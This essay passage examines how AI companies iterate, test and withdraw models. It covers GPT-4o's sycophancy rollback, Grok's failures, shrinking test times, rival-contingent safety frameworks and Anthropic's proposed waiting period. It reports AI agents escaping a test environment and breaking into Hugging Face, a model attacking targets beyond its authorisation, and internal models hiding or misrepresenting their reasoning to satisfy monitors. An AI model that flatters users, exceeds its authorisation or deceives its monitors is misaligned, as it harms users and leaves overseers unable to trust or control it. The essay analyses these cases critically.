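On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used for most ChatGPT conversations. The new version flattered users, praised their bad ideas, fed their anger and encouraged some of them to act on impulse. Screenshots of its replies spread over the weekend. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

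OpenAI soon explained publicly that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new signal seems to have weakened another that had kept flattery in check. The company promised to test for flattery in future and to treat such problems as a reason to stop a launch.

All five conditions held, whereas the Navy took nearly two years to meet them with a torpedo. The company's users noticed the problem within hours, and its engineers found a likely cause within days. The company controlled every copy, so it could replace them all at once, and it had a test for the next version.

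Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But the company had no formal test for flattery, and users in trials liked the new version, so managers had only the testers' impressions to weigh against favourable data. OpenAI could have caught the problem without releasing the model.

Withdrawing a model also gets harder once people depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, subscribers attached to the old model complained so loudly that the company restored it for them within days.

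A failure small enough for a company to survive may still kill a user. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April, which followed months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility, but it introduced parental controls that September.

Quick repairs can also leave the underlying problem unfixed. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring. In July, after another change, Grok praised Hitler. Around the New Year it made sexualised images of real people, including children, at users' request. The three failures had different immediate causes, but xAI dealt with each one after a public outcry, which suggests that there is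 probably a problem with how it tests.

### What OpenAI learned from the escape

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was a far more serious failure than flattery, and OpenAI again drew a lesson quickly, building a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its users have authorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something outside its permitted target 48 percent of the time, while the model GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 44 days after it disclosed the escape.

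A fall from 48 percent to zero is a large improvement, but some risk may remain. A standard rule of thumb is that if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 3 percent, which is high for a model that carries out millions of tasks.

The larger worry is that models may behave better when someone is watching. In *Scoop*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, Mills (2026) describes advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or give a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors. A torpedo couldn't detect that it was being tested, but if a model can, a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety, and AI companies' advantage in seeing failures shrinks as their models improve.

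### Shorter intervals and shorter tests

OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported Astra's launch the same day. Comparing only these major releases exaggerates the acceleration, because OpenAI also releases many models in between. GPT-5.1 followed GPT-5 after 97 days, and GPT-5.2 came 29 days later. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), that model's safety report, is dated 17 November, 75 days after Astra's release.

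Iteration requires small, frequent steps, but a version number is a poor guide to the size of a step. On one test of hacking ability, GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours to break in, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4.

Competition affects some of these release dates. In December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI, and GPT-5.2 came out within two weeks. OpenAI said it had been working on the model for months, so the rivalry may have affected when the model was released more than how it was developed.

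Testing time has fallen too. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one recalled that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had automated much of the work and was striking a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves time on existing tests but helps less in finding dangers nobody has thought of.

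Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The four days of testing ended four days before the date on the system card. OpenAI also ran its own tests. AISI's 12 runs, at a typical 15.4 hours each, would have taken more than a week one after another, so it must have done several at once. Models that can work on a task for days will take days to test, and no reported term of the White House Accord sets a minimum testing time.

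The intervals between releases could become much shorter if AI takes over more of the research. According to Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, developers' need for more computing power still causes some delays. Faster progress would make extreme risks harder to manage, and developers who believed they had to "rush or fall behind" would become less cautious.

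### How long a test lasts

Tests become obsolete as models improve, and AISI's hacking tests are a good measure of how fast. AISI builds simulated company networks and checks whether a model can take them over without human help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but got stuck on a second network, Cooling Tower.

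Cooling Tower remained unsolved for about another month. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos had solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. According to The Decoder, the newest models had by then saturated the institute's tests, meaning the tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

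AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from a security firm. Unlike its earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to last much longer. AISI cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with the models.

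The result does show, though, how short a test's useful life can be. Five months is twice the interval between OpenAI's last two frontier releases, and the test was out of date the first time anyone used it. A test that every new model passes can't show whether the next one is more dangerous. With the Mark 14, by contrast, the Navy had simple tests that would have worked at any time, but it put off doing them.

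### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because every copy ran on computers the company controlled. Meta, DeepSeek and some other companies have no such control over the models that people download from them. They can publish a better version, but users who liked the faulty one can keep it. Users can also undo a downloaded model's safety training, as researchers at Palisade Research did with one of Meta's models in 2023 for less than $200.

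Gibbons cites two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful capability that others can keep improving. A wartime government could halt its bombing by grounding its bombers, a kind of control that developers lack after such a release.

Outsiders can study downloadable models closely and publish the faults they find, which makes failures more visible and easier to trace. However, the developer can't fix the copies already in use. That trade-off is reasonable for a model with modest capabilities, but not for one that could help someone make a biological weapon, since understanding the fault afterwards would do little to make up for the harm.

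In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first downloadable language model in years to run more safety tests. Altman explained that once the model was out, nobody could pull it back. Before releasing it in August, the company trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what criminals might achieve. Companies may therefore be less careful before a release when they can correct mistakes later, because a developer that expects to fix a fault within the week has less reason to look for it beforehand.

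### Models that outsiders don't see

Companies use some models internally that they never sell. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking accidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. A company controls these models completely, so it can withdraw one at any time. But only its own staff see most of the failures, and those staff answer to managers who want the model to work, much as the Navy's torpedo experts answered to superiors who wanted the torpedo to work.

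Outsiders learn about these failures when they are harmed by one or when the company decides to tell them. Companies do disclose some information. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 has a section on how the company uses the model internally, and on 30 November Anthropic reported that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The developers assess these risks themselves, and the summaries go to officials rather than the public.

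Hugging Face noticed because somebody had broken into its systems. If a model quietly did its work badly, or gave researchers misleading results about its successor's safety, there would be no victim outside the company to report it.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for and the protections they will add as models become more capable. Several now let a company weaken its protections if a rival moves first.

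In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that it might adopt some measures only if other developers did too.

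Anthropic already had a similar clause. In February 2026 it went further and gave up its promise not to train a more capable model unless it already had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors went ahead.

These clauses have a sensible purpose. If a careless rival has already released a dangerous model, a careful company does little to protect the public by withholding a similar one. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful competitor sets the standard for all the others, and a promise to stay slightly above that standard means less each time it drops.

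Governments once made a similar promise about poison gas. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 ban on using it but reserved the right to use it against an enemy that did so first. Hardly anyone used it on European battlefields in the Second World War, partly for fear of retaliation. An AI company that weakens its own safeguards does not punish its rival, so its clause allowing this gives the rival no reason to hold back.

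Dario Amodei believes that competition can also spread safety practices, which he calls a race to the top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies often become much more interested in the practice. The companies' safety frameworks offer some evidence of this influence. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own within about eight months, but escape clauses then spread between the same companies.

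### Models held back

AI companies have also slowed down voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too powerful for general release and gave it only to selected partners. This gave the partners a little time to find and fix security flaws, but within five months OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra, which could break into a far better defended network with its safeguards off.

By autumn the doubts had spread to whole families of models. Mills reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit first.

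Worried sources are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist, so we can't tell from the report how common these fears are. But the companies did not dismiss the report. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even at a cost. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Amodei confirmed some of the report in his essay.

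By the time Mills's report appeared, Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the training delay. The company moved staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. This suggests that extra time can help a company find and fix problems, and that Anthropic's usual pace had left many unfixed.

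This is strong evidence that the wartime pattern does not simply carry over to commercial AI. Groves would not wait two days for better weather at Trinity, whereas Anthropic gave up six weeks even with competitors close behind and many spending commitments to meet. Investors did not punish the company, at least at first. Its shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, but they rose about 8 percent, to nearly $99, in early trading on the day Amodei published his essay. One morning's trading proves little, but a chief executive afraid of the market would hardly have expected the shares to rise.

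However, holding models back makes it harder to learn how they fail. Some people inside the companies want to keep the best models for internal use and sell only what those models produce. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would also end the kind of large-scale use that exposed GPT-4o's flattery within hours. The companies would still use their most powerful models, but fewer people would be able to see them fail.

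### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's main reason for slowing down is that developers need time to apply what they learn. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman agreed within hours, and by the end of the day the four biggest laboratories supported a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

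The November essay is more specific. Models now help to build their successors, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without that help. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one, though researchers could keep using older models. He also wants compulsory risk assessments and audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and the government to have the power to block dangerous training or releases. He still opposes a general pause because he thinks it is impossible to achieve and would let authoritarian states get ahead.

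Until there is a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days. The tester who found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months would have needed the full 60 days. Amodei may lengthen the wait, and he argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues during each wait using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. The figures depend on a speculative forecast, but the reason for the small effect would hold in most other forecasts.

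The critics who most fear superintelligence think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and an agreement with Beijing.

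David Sacks, Trump's adviser, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the big companies because smaller ones can't afford them. He argues that large laboratories can spread the fixed costs of audits and evaluators over one family of models, while businesses that adapt many small models for their own use cannot. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

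Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more on small companies, but Congress could exempt them. His objection is weaker against the waiting period, which wouldn't affect a business that never trains a frontier model. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported that in September he had asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic has now shown that they don't need it, but it was willing to wait only 14 days alone and wants the law to require everyone to wait at least 60.
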